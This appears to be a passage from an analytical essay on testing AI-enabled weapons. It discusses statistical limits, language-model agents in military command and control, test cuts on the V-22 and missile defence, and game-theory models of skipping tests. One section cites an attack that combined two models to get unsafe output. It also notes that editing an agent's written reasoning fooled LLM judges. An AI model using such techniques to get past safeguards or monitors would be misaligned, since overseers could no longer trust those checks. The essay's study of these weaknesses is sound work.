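A tester might think of snow but may not foresee every other condition that matters. The National Academies committee considered it certain that AI models in use will meet conditions absent from their training data. The Pentagon test office's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concedes that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output and because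 the output depends in complicated ways on the training data.

An enemy will look for failures on purpose. Suppose one pattern of netting makes a tank invisible to the software, and only 1 tank in 10,000 has it. Once the enemy discovers the pattern, they will put it on every tank. Likewise, an enemy may look for a way to make a school bus look like a missile launcher. Testers can hire people to hunt for such tricks, but a failed hunt shows only that those people did not find one in the time they had.

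Updates cause a different problem. Jack Shanahan, the Joint AI Center's first director, expects them to come in "hours and days, not months and years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Retraining on new examples changes the numbers inside the model, so it may fail on cases it used to get right. An army that updates its software weekly and flies 20 test missions a day has time for 140 trials of each version. Even if the system passed them all, the army could not show a failure rate below about 2%. But Shanahan warns that a model without regular updates will go stale, and that the enemy will learn to corrupt it.

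### Language-model agents in command and control

The recognition software has a fixed task: it takes in video and draws boxes around objects. A language-model agent receives a goal, chooses its own steps, uses other software and may keep notes for next time. In June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which is meant to use such agents to scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised "rigorous testing". Agent Network is part of command and control, the work of directing forces in a mission.

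*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how far existing methods could support such a promise. The researchers collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen specialists. The practices relied on eight assumptions about the system being tested, and the researchers argue that agents weaken all eight.

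One assumption behind the usual statistical formulas is that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. An agent's output at each step becomes its input at the next, so a small early difference can grow into a different plan. Two headquarters could give an agent the same problem and receive different options, even if neither made a mistake. Testers would have to run each problem many times and measure how much the results vary. Where errors are correlated, the formulas make the results look more certain than they are.

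Another assumption is that test results stay valid until somebody declares a change. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea and passes it from one watch to the next, with its own earlier inferences mixed in with the observations. After a month, these notes have changed how the agent behaves, but the software's version number is the same, so nothing prompts a retest. Wiping the notes would keep the test results valid but remove much of the reason for having the agent.

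Testing the parts separately does not show how they will work together. One agent may produce a sound supply plan and another a sound strike plan, but the two plans may assume that the same units are in different places. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, though each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker deliberately exploited the combination, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often a military system would fail.

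Marking the answers is also hard. A system can take a dangerous step on the way to an acceptable final plan, so testers need to examine the whole sequence of actions. They can use another language model as a judge, but studies have found that rewording the marking instructions changes its verdicts. Altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues think such judges are better suited to exploration than to certification.

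The researchers conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how these systems will behave. More mature methods might support narrower claims, such as that an agent is reliable in one advisory role under stated conditions, or that a separate program blocks certain actions unless they were authorised beforehand. The conclusion covers only published methods, and classified programmes may be ahead of them. The researchers also inferred the weaknesses from how agents work instead of demonstrating them in operational tests. They left the assessment of human supervision for later work, which matters because armies often offer supervision as the remedy.

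### Working with limited evidence

An army can make testing easier by approving the vehicle-recognition software for fewer conditions. If it approves the software only for open desert in daylight, a few hundred test missions can cover those conditions fairly well. A former chief AI officer of the US geospatial intelligence agency similarly argues in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* that the government should accredit models for specific uses instead of giving them blanket approval. But the limits are hard to keep to. Software can check the time and its location, but it may not be able to detect that refugees have filled a road that was empty during the tests. Troops who come under attack at dusk will also be reluctant to switch it off.

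The army can also field a few of the software's functions first. The software might flag tanks, which are distinctive, while engineers keep testing its recognition of military lorries, which resemble civilian ones. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* takes this idea from Wojton and colleagues. It also takes from them the idea of increasing a system's autonomy in steps, as hospitals do with junior doctors. The software might begin on archived video, then work beside analysts who watch the full live feed, and only later choose which parts of the feed the analysts see.

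However, the record from one step doesn't automatically justify the next. Analysts watching the full picture will catch vehicles that the software misses, but nobody will catch them once the analysts see only what it flags. The early steps are useful as evidence only if the army records every correction the analysts make.

When real trials are scarce, a computer can run 30,000 simulated missions overnight, but a clean result bounds the failure rate only in the simulator, which may differ from the rate in the air. Josh Wallin, who wrote the CNAS report, describes in Air & Space Forces Magazine an autonomous dogfighting program from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. When engineers put it in a real aircraft with a test pilot aboard, the novel manoeuvres that had excited them were often the reason the pilot switched it off. Simulation is better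 at finding failures than at proving their absence, and the army still needs real flights to check the simulator.

Testers who compare the system with a human alternative are asking whether it is safer than what the army would otherwise use, rather than whether it is safe. The comparison doesn't always require less testing. Telling a failure rate of 1 in 100 from one of 2 in 100 with the usual statistical confidence takes about 2,300 missions with the software and as many without it. The software and human analysts may also fail differently, because a faulty model makes the same mistake on every drone that carries it, while analysts tend to make different mistakes from one another.

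After each update, engineers can rerun the software on a stored collection of old cases and add every new failure to it. This is quick and catches many accidental losses of skill. But developers who see the collection often enough will start to build software that does well on it, so the army should keep some cases secret from them. Somebody must also decide when a series of small updates has in effect produced a new weapon. For wartime, Shanahan suggests training people to test AI within fighting units, since there may be no time to send each version back to a central laboratory. But those testers would work under the commander who wants the update.

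Testing should continue through monitoring once the system is in real use. The National Academies committee wanted aircraft and other platforms to record what their sensors saw and what the model did, so that engineers could detect a decline in the model's performance and retrain it. Units at the front often lack the bandwidth to send that data back. It is harder still to find out whether the model identified a target correctly, and nobody may ever know. If the software flags a bus as a military target and a missile destroys it, the wreck may lie in enemy territory, and the army may record a successful strike.

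The Pentagon's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also includes runtime assurance, in which a simpler program monitors the system and intervenes when it goes outside set limits. This can prevent some failures instead of just recording them, if engineers can write down the limits and the simpler program can detect when the system crosses them.

### Whether adequate testing is possible

The first duty is therefore open to the objection that it is either impossible to meet or a formality. No army could realistically show that its recognition software will fail in war less than once in 10,000 missions, so requiring that kind of proof would forbid all such weapons. But if the duty requires only as much testing as is feasible, an army can run whatever tests it has time for, file the results and field the weapon.

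The duty to test comes from the claim that testing lowers the risk of unjust harm, so what a test must show should depend on how bad a failure would be and what the army would do without the weapon. This answers the objection, which rests on the assumption that every weapon needs the same proof. Suppose a long record shows that analysts without the software nominate a civilian vehicle in 1 mission in 50. If the software then completes 299 missions without that error, in conditions like those of the planned use, the army has a good reason to prefer it for that use. Those missions fall far short of proving the software safe, but the army was already accepting a higher risk by relying on analysts alone.

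For other weapons, the duty does amount to a ban, at least for now. If software could launch a large attack with nobody able to stop it, a single failure might start a war, and no army could run enough realistic trials to make that risk acceptably small. There is also no ordinary human record to compare the software with. A duty can reasonably permit some weapons and forbid others. On the evidence from Richard and colleagues, this one would currently forbid giving a language-model agent a broad role in command but might allow a narrow advisory one. The army couldn't make the broad role permissible just by adding an officer to approve the agent's decisions, because it would first have to show that officers in that position catch the agent's mistakes.

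The danger that testing becomes a formality is harder to dismiss. Richard and colleagues point out that results can satisfy every procedural requirement without justifying the step from tested behaviour to behaviour in the field. An army that wants a weapon can also skew the comparison by using its worst analysts on their worst day. The best safeguard is probably to make rejecting the weapon a real possibility. Before the tests begin, the army would write down the conditions, the pass mark and what counts as a failure, and give someone outside the programme the power to stop the weapon being fielded. Otherwise an army can field a weapon with known faults, as happened with Patriot.

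Even with an honest programme, the invented army needs 150 days of missions without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and a rival that skips the tests can use its own software throughout that time. Pinelis told her audience that the Pentagon need not be the fastest to develop AI, and should aim for "fast enough and better". Shanahan also thinks it risky to rush AI into the field for fear of losing to China, since systems would then fail in battle. They may well be right over a long competition, even though the rival can start sooner.

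## Why tests were cut short on the V-22 aircraft and American missile defence

A state may field a weapon early because a rival is ahead, but governments also cut tests short for other reasons. Two American programmes help to separate these reasons. Many of the planned tests of the V-22 Osprey, a Marine Corps transport aircraft, were dropped to meet a budget and a schedule. The United States began fielding ground-based missile defence in 2004, with much of the technology unproven, because the president wanted protection from other countries' missiles.

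Both cases are relevant to AI-enabled weapons because the managers, generals and politicians who decide to stop testing would face similar deadlines. Neither case involves AI, and the faults lay mostly in rotors, rockets and sensors.

### Testing the V-22 to a deadline

The V-22 has a large rotor at each wingtip. It takes off like a helicopter, then tilts the rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. In April 2000, one crashed during operational testing and killed 19 Marines. Investigators believed it had entered vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. This can happen to any rotorcraft that descends fast with little forward speed. A helicopter in this state usually hits the ground upright, but a V-22 can lose lift on one rotor while the other keeps it, which makes the aircraft roll sharply and dive.

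GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter from Congress's auditors to the defence secretary, reports that the V-22's development flights began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule. To recover time and money, the programme cut one set of tests, on the aircraft's flying qualities, from 103 test conditions to 49, and then flew only 33 of those.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) describes all 103 as tests of vortex ring state. GAO's briefing papers indicate that the set also included other tests, so the programme skipped fewer than 70 tests of that hazard. Some of the gaps were still at low speed, where vortex ring state occurs. The 16 conditions that stayed in the plan but were never flown were all for a heavily loaded aircraft at 0, 40 or 80 knots.

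Nobody can be sure that the missing flights would have saved the 19 Marines. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, said engineers knew when they set the flight limits that vortex ring state was possible, but did not expect the sudden roll. The Navy's testers blamed incomplete testing of fast descents for a flight manual that did not warn pilots clearly enough, and they noted that the simulator did not reproduce the loss of control. In the programme's defence, DOT&E observed that other military rotorcraft, most of which did not have two rotors side by side, had historically relied on general restrictions instead of such tests.

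The operational tests had also been made easier, so the aircraft could pass more of them without improving. GAO counted 21 requests for waivers, which excused the aircraft from things it could not yet do. It could not fly in icing conditions or practise air combat manoeuvres, so the testers tried neither. A revised test plan dropped amphibious operations from the list of what testers had to assess, although the aircraft was for the Marines. The distance allowed for a short take-off on land rose from 500 feet to 3,000.

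Scharre quotes the programme manager as later saying that a funding deadline "was more important than making sure we'd done all the testing we ...". According to NPR's *Osprey Report* (2001), some Marine pilots said that the corps had ignored known flaws because it wanted the Pentagon to pay for full production.

GAO thought the problem went well beyond the V-22. A failed test makes a programme look less attractive and exposes it to budget cuts, so managers have a reason to put off difficult tests and say little about the results. Early production also protects a programme politically. Defense and the National Interest, a website critical of Pentagon purchasing, argued that contractors use it to spread jobs across congressional districts, which makes the weapon hard to cancel. These incentives to delay tests and start production early can exist without a foreign rival.

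Career concerns may also have played a part, though the evidence is thinner. Burns (2001) reported in *Officials* that the commander of the only Osprey squadron had admitted telling subordinates to falsify maintenance records. Reliability was one of the aircraft's weakest points, and a decision on full production was pending. The commander had little to gain from honest figures, but his motive can only be inferred.

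A second V-22 crashed in December 2000, killing four more people, after its hydraulics failed and a software fault made things worse. *Rushing to Failure*, a Washington Post editorial on the investigation, noted that the underlying problem, wires rubbing against hydraulic lines, had been identified in 1999 but not resolved. Inspectors then found the same chafing in all eight of the Marines' remaining V-22s. Patriot's faulty identification system was also a known problem that had not been fixed.

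The V-22 did not fly again until May 2002. This time, according to DOT&E, each block of testing began only when the necessary earlier tests were complete, and fast descents were tested first. DOT&E's *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Lift Aircraft* records that the office judged the testing adequate in September 2005 and that full production then went ahead. The decision on full production was originally due in December 2000, so the programme was nearly five years late after cutting tests to save time.

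The V-22 case also weakens the argument, made against premise 4, that armies will hold back from unreliable weapons out of concern for their own troops. An unsafe V-22 was dangerous mainly to the Marines in it, and the programme cut the tests anyway. Scharre doesn't think the Pentagon knowingly traded lives for an aircraft. Nobody knows the accident rate of a new technology, and an organisation that badly wants the technology may persuade itself that the risk is low. Slow bureaucracies can also proceed without enough testing. The F-35 fighter, Scharre's other example, took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment, yet went into production before its first test flight.

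### Missile defence by presidential order

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is designed to stop a small number of long-range missiles while their warheads coast through space. Satellites detect the launch and radars track the warhead. A three-stage rocket then carries a "kill vehicle" towards it. The kill vehicle has to pick out the warhead from any decoys and collide with it.

In August 2000, DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, concluded that test results supported further development of the missile defence system but not deployment. Two of the three intercept attempts had failed, and President Clinton left the decision to his successor. In December 2002, President Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin fielding the system in 2004. Test results clearly didn't prompt this change in policy, since another test failed that same month when the kill vehicle didn't separate from its booster.

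GAO's *Missile Defense* (2003) gives "hostile states" investing in longer-range missiles as the reason for the hurry on missile defence. The most prominent of these states was North Korea, which had fired a rocket over Japan in 1998. Other countries' weapons were not the stated reason for the hurry on the V-22.

The Pentagon had already loosened its usual controls in January 2002, when the defence secretary reorganised missile defence as a broad research effort without formal requirements from the armed services. American law normally requires independent operational testing before full-rate production. The 2004 fielding involved no decision to begin full-rate production, so the Missile Defense Agency planned no operational test. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004) also reports that the agency cut its intercept tests up to the end of fiscal year 2005 from 19 to 12. Eight of the 12 had already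 taken place, largely under conditions that DOT&E had criticised as unrealistic.

By June 2003, GAO considered only two of the system's ten critical technologies mature: the kill vehicle's infrared sensor and the software that planned each engagement. The radars were furthest behind. The main one, Cobra Dane in Alaska, had been observing Russian missile tests and needed new software to track a warhead in real time. The Missile Defense Agency had no plans to include it in intercept tests through 2007, and hoped to check it by watching foreign missile launches. The agency had not yet flight-tested any part of the system in the form soldiers would use.

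GAO says plainly that the agency began assembling the system from immature technologies because the president had ordered it to field something in 2004. This is close to the best official evidence there could be for premise 4. It is still somewhat uncertain how much the threat from North Korea explains the hurry. Bush had campaigned on missile defence in 2000, so he might have hurried even if North Korea had done less.

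### Whether the partly tested defence was worth having

The defenders of the missile defence decision had a better argument than the V-22's managers. The Marines could keep flying their old helicopters if the V-22 was delayed, but the United States had no other defence against a long-range missile, and even an unreliable interceptor might save a city. The defence secretary promised only a "very preliminary, modest capability". An interceptor that misses is also less likely to kill the wrong people than a faulty targeting system, so premise 1, on the danger of untested weapons, applies less strongly to it.

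If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting and the crew fire four at one warhead, the chance that at least one hits is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The ten interceptors in place by the end of 2005 would then have been enough for two warheads. But this calculation assumes that the interceptors fail independently. A shared design fault could make all four miss, and testing is the way to find such a fault.

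The interceptors had faults in common. In 2010, one flight test failed because a worker had left out a small piece of locking wire, and another failed because of design problems in the unit that tracks the kill vehicle's position and speed. By then, according to the Arms Control Association's *Advice From a Missile Defense Sleuth*, the manufacturer had delivered 12 of 23 interceptors without a successful flight test. The cost of fixing and flight-testing the weapon rose from $236 million to nearly $2 billion. GAO, in a passage quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, also put the delay at six and a half years and blamed the decision to build interceptors before testing was complete.

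The defenders' other argument was that fielding a system can be a way of testing it. The sites in Alaska and California belonged to a "test bed" that would give the agency new launch points and five more areas of the Pacific in which to attempt intercepts. DOT&E favoured these plans because the old range had allowed only slow, short engagements. However, the country would depend most on the interceptors at the main Alaskan base and the Cobra Dane radar, and these would not be used in intercept tests until late 2007 at the earliest. For several years, the agency would therefore learn less from them than from the rest of the system.

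Early fielding put equipment in place sooner than the agency had first planned. But GAO found that by December 2005 the agency had fielded 10 of these interceptors instead of 20, and that the whole first phase of missile defence had cost about $1 billion more than its $6.7 billion goal. Because flight tests were delayed, nobody could verify how well the system worked.

The later test record is mixed. By the Pentagon's count, nine of 17 intercept tests had succeeded since 1999, though the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers that count generous. With so few tests, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 75%, and even that range assumes that all 17 tested the same design under the same conditions, which they did not. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2018) records that the system first hit a target of intercontinental range in fiscal year 2017. That was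 at least 12 years after the first interceptors went into service. The crew first fired a salvo in a test in March 2019. Inside Defense reported that this was 13 years behind schedule, and that auditors still rated the tests as less than 50% realistic.

A partly tested defence may well have been better than none, but only if leaders knew how little it could do. A president who believed the interceptors would work might take a risk in a crisis that he would otherwise avoid. In 2018, GAO was still recommending that the agency explain the system's limitations better to commanders and decision makers.

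The deadlines also outlasted the original emergency. GAO advised the Missile Defense Agency to delay production of an upgraded interceptor until it had hit a target in a test, but the Pentagon refused. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *More Problems with U.S. Missile Defense Interceptors* quotes the Pentagon's reason, which was that waiting would endanger the defence secretary's goal of having 44 interceptors in place by the end of 2017. That goal was set in response to North Korea, but by this stage officials were mainly trying to reach 44 on time, and interceptors counted towards the total whether or not they had passed a test.

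### THAAD and the cost of waiting

Another American interceptor, the Theater High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), began in much the same way. It defends a smaller area against shorter-range missiles. The Army awarded the contract in 1992 and wanted an early prototype it could use in a national emergency. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1997) reports that the interceptor missed its target in March 1997, as it had in all three earlier attempts.

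GAO's *Missile Defense* (1999) collected explanations from the military and outside experts. The flight schedule was so tight that engineers could not do enough ground testing to find faults before a launch, or correct them properly before the next one. The demand for an early prototype also distracted managers from developing the interceptor itself. The interceptors they flew carried too few instruments to provide the best data. The haste therefore left less time for tests and meant that engineers learned less from each one, including the misses.

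The Pentagon then restructured the programme and accepted that it would have less to field early on. THAAD entered service in 2008, 16 years after the contract. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says THAAD has been more thoroughly and successfully tested than the long-range system. The comparison is suggestive at best, because THAAD intercepts shorter-range missiles, which are slower and easier to hit. The wait also left troops without THAAD for most of those 16 years.

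In February 1998, according to SpaceNews, an expert panel led by the retired general Larry Welch blamed inadequate missile-defence testing on unrealistic schedules driven by a perceived "urgency of the need", and called the result a "rush to failure". The Pentagon slowed THAAD down after that warning, but four years later the president's order set a fixed deadline for the long-range system.

### Rivals, budgets and premise 4

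Missile defence supports premise 4, since a government that felt threatened fielded a weapon before finishing its tests. The V-22 shows that a government can do the same without feeling threatened. The aircraft's managers cut its tests in the late 1990s, when the United States had no military rival of comparable strength. They were competing with other programmes for money.

The two motives are often hard to tell apart. Scharre argues that fear of falling behind may push armies into a race to the bottom on safety, but anyone who wants a programme funded can cite a rival, whether or not they fear it. Official documents that mention a foreign threat are therefore weaker evidence for premise 4 than they first appear. GAO's account of the 2002 order is stronger evidence than most because it connects the order to particular technologies that the agency would otherwise have proved first.

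This limits what the second duty can achieve. Even if a state convinces its rival that its AI-enabled weapons are no threat, the rival's programme managers may still lose their funding if a test goes badly, and its contractors will still want to start production. Reassurance is worth attempting if fear causes much of the haste, but it does not address the other causes. To address those, each government has to change how it runs its own programmes. For example, it could start each stage only when the previous one is complete, whatever the date, as the V-22 programme did after the crashes.

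## Two rival states deciding whether to test

A government might respond to fear of a rival by buying more weapons and still test every one. The second duty addresses a narrower danger, that fear will make the government skip the tests. Whether it skips them depends on what it expects to gain by fielding a weapon early and on what it thinks the rival will do.

### Why AI may alarm a rival

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why two conditions make a security dilemma worse. The first is that attack has the advantage over defence, which makes waiting dangerous. The second is that defensive arms look like offensive ones, so a state that only wants to protect itself cannot show this through the arms it buys.

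Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid a foreign coast or cut a rival off from its colonies. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British often forgot that they could seize Germany's trade and colonies in any quarrel.

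*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* gives five reasons why AI may make the dilemma worse. The AI in a weapon is software, which a rival cannot see. It changes so quickly that even a good estimate soon goes out of date. AI also has so many uses that a rival will struggle to keep track of them. States have little shared experience of AI-enabled weapons, which leaves them little common ground for negotiating limits. Finally, a weapon that acts at machine speed may seem to give a decisive advantage, which makes striking first look attractive.

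The point about speed is open to doubt, because speed also helps defenders. Patriot has an automatic mode because missiles can arrive too fast for people to manage each step, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* says armies already need automation for the close defence of ships, bases and vehicles. But speed can start a competition whether it favours attackers or defenders. In 2016 Robert Work, then the Pentagon's deputy secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad".

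The hidden software probably matters most for testing, because a rival that cannot inspect it cannot tell whether anyone has tested it, so it has to guess.

### A game of testing and skipping

Suppose two states are each developing a target-recognition system. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to test fully or skip the tests and field the system immediately. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

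| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| State tests | 4 | 1 |
| State skips | 3 | 2 |

If both states test, both get reliable weapons and neither gets a head start. If only one skips testing, it gets a head start, but with a weapon it can't rely on. The other state does worst, because it is still testing when its rival is already armed.

Let *p* be the probability, in the state's own estimate, that the rival tests. Its expected payoffs are:

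Testing: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

Skipping: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Testing and skipping are equally good when *p* is one half, so testing is best if the rival is at least as likely to test as to skip. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who would all rather share a stag but will each chase a rabbit if they expect someone else to.

Reassurance can work here, because a minister who sees a 60% chance that the rival will test will also test, while one who sees a 40% chance will skip testing, even if they agree about everything else. Suspicion can also be self-fulfilling. Jervis points out that a hunter who voices doubts about the others makes them more likely to desert.

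If the payoff for skipping alone rises from 3 to 5, skipping is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than testing. Both states therefore skip and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both tested. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Reassurance fails in it because a state that is certain its rival will test would get 5 by skipping and only 4 by testing.

Jervis notes that repetition can make cooperation possible. Suppose the states face the same choice every year, and each tests until the other skips, then skips for good. A state that skips gains 1 this year and loses 2 in every later year, so it does better by testing as long as next year's payoff counts at least a third as much as this year's. But the threat of skipping for good works only if each state finds out when the other has skipped, which is difficult when the software is hidden.

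In the final case, the lone skipper's payoff returns to 3 and the payoff when both skip falls from 2 to 0, because untested weapons fail their owners. Skipping is now worth 3*p*, always 1 less than testing, so each state should test whatever its rival does, and neither needs reassurance. Such failures would presumably hurt a lone skipper too, but lowering its payoff below 3 would only strengthen the case for testing.

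*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives similar payoff tables for the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, and warns readers to look at the order of the payoffs, not the particular numbers. The order determines which of these games the states are in, but the one-half threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs. If the lone skipper gets 3.9 instead of 3 in the Stag Hunt, a state has to be about 91% sure that its rival will test before testing is its best choice, and hostile governments are rarely that sure of each other.

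### What decides which game it is

A state's incentive to skip testing depends heavily on the value of a head start. The invented army in the worked test programme needed 150 days of missions without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If war is unlikely in those 150 days, or if the software would make little difference to a war, a state gains very little by skipping its tests while its rival completes them. If the government expects an attack within months, the gain could easily be large enough to create a Prisoner's Dilemma.

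A lead in AI may also be short-lived. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He argues, about AI safety rules in general, that a country which gives up safeguards for a lead soon loses the lead. A lead of a few months may still be enough in a war, though.

A state's incentive to test also depends on who suffers when an untested weapon fails. If the victims are its own troops, it has a reason to test regardless of what its rival does, but armies are used to accidents, which weakens that reason. By Scharre's count, accidents outside combat killed over 5,000 American service members from 2006 to 2020, nearly 32% of all deaths in the force. If the victims are foreign civilians, a government may ignore them. And if a failure leaves the owner roughly where it would have been without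 the weapon, as with American missile defence in 2004, skipping tests can look best regardless of what the rival does.

A disaster that would hit both states gives a state more reason to test only if it expects its rival to test. Suppose that in the Stag Hunt both states lose 2 points if either skips. A state that expects its rival to skip will suffer that loss whatever it does. It gets −1 by testing and 0 by skipping, so it still skips. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI and reaches a bleaker result, in which the players deploy early as if the risk did not exist, however large the disaster. A suspicious government may therefore be less likely to test because it fears a flash war between automated systems than because it fears its weapons will fire on its own side.

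Jervis thinks the security dilemma is driven most strongly by the fear of being exploited, which here means being the only one to test. Suppose a state's other forces are strong enough that testing alone is worth 1.8 to it instead of 1. In the Stag Hunt it should then test even if there is only a one in six chance that its rival will. A state that would be safe even if its rival cheated can wait and see. Some Americans opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb because they thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters of the programme thought catastrophe would then be "all but certain". But when a state is safe because it is much stronger than its neighbours, the neighbours have more to fear.

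The decision depends on what officials believe, and they may not have considered every outcome. A British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan compared what would happen if only Britain built one, only Russia did, or both did, and recommended building. Jervis observes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. A defence ministry that considers only whether to skip its tests before or after its rival does would make the same mistake.

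### Models with degrees of safety

Real governments choose how much to test, not just whether to. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

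A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The number *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For two teams and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
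| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 23% |

Less enmity makes the race safer but, surprisingly, more knowledge makes it more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, so a disaster requires even the winner to be weak. Teams that know both capabilities cut safety whenever they are close together, even if both are strong. Teams are also more tempted to skimp on safety when skill counts for less. If the maximum capability is 1 instead of 2, the chance of disaster at full enmity is 50% when teams know neither capability, 67% when each knows only its own, and 67% when they know both.

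The model fits AI-enabled weapons only loosely. It assumes that only the winner builds anything, whereas two rival armies will both field their software. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster harms everyone equally. A strike on a misidentified bus, however, harms mainly the people on it. The model also treats safety purely as delay, but testing a real weapon also reveals faults, and fixing them makes the weapon work better.

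*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to its model of a race between two states. The state that performs better is more likely to win, but not certain to. A number *m*, which the paper calls decisiveness, sets how much a lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.1 has a chance of just over 50% if *m* is 1, and about 73% if *m* is 10.

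States generally cut safety more in decisive races, because each cut improves their chances of winning more. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. In the main simulation, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous when *m* is above that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser's carelessness adds to the danger, which is closer to the case of two armies that both field weapons. The race becomes more dangerous because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care. In another version, the states differ in how much they mind a disaster, as the researchers expect democracies and autocracies do. A democracy then takes less care against an autocracy than against another democracy.

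Regan and Davidovic's historical cases include the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. This supports their advice against boasting, but it isn't direct evidence for premise 4, that a threatened rival may field weapons without adequate testing, because it shows that an alarmed government built many more missiles but not that it tested them less.

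The results on information also complicate Emery-Xu and colleagues' advice that states should be more open. Revealing how capable a weapon is could make a close rival hurry. Sharing test procedures, which they did not model, might well be safer because it need not reveal capability. However, a detailed account of the tests a weapon has passed also reveals something about what it can do.

They also think that states developing the next fighter jet or tank are unlikely to cut many corners on safety, even against a bitter enemy, because they would lose little by coming second. This is a problem for premise 4, because software that helps an analyst find lorries looks more like a better tank than like the first atomic bomb. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, also gives some grounds for optimism. In that model, a state that is behind doesn't use the risky technology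 until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable.

### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two or more states to raise military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not for domestic reasons. Military spending normally grows 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows more than 10% and sometimes as much as 25%. Bloomberg Government estimated American military spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget, which Scharre thought was far too little to count as an arms race.

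Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports a budget request of $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027, 42% more than the year before. The request includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that works on drones and other uncrewed systems, up from $225.9 million in 2026. That is about 3.6% of the request, or five times Scharre's earlier percentage.

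The two percentages measure different things. Scharre's figure covered research on AI, while the new one covers drones, many of which may use little AI, and leaves out AI projects elsewhere in the budget. DefenseScoop (2026) lists AI and data infrastructure as a separate priority in the request. The jump from $225.9 million is also partly due to bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all uncrewed efforts, including training and maintenance. ExecutiveGov makes a broader comparison, putting spending on drones and defences against them at more than $74 billion, three times the 2026 level.

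Congress also had to approve the funding. Most of the group's money depended on reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). In May, Defense One (2026) called that route complicated and uncertain.

If Congress grants close to the full request, American spending on both defence overall and drones will easily pass Wallace's threshold. Scharre's spending figure would then no longer support his verdict for the United States. But Wallace's definition requires at least two states, and American budget documents cannot show whether China or Russia is raising its spending as fast. They also don't show how much of the American increase comes from rivalry and how much from domestic politics.

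Other writers define arms races more loosely. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, say that arms-race dynamics are already observable, and point to the spread of AI that armies have tried in battle and to the exchange of knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They are more cautious about whether war pushes armies to deploy systems too early, which they think depends on how much performance an army gives up for safety and how much it values predictable weapons.

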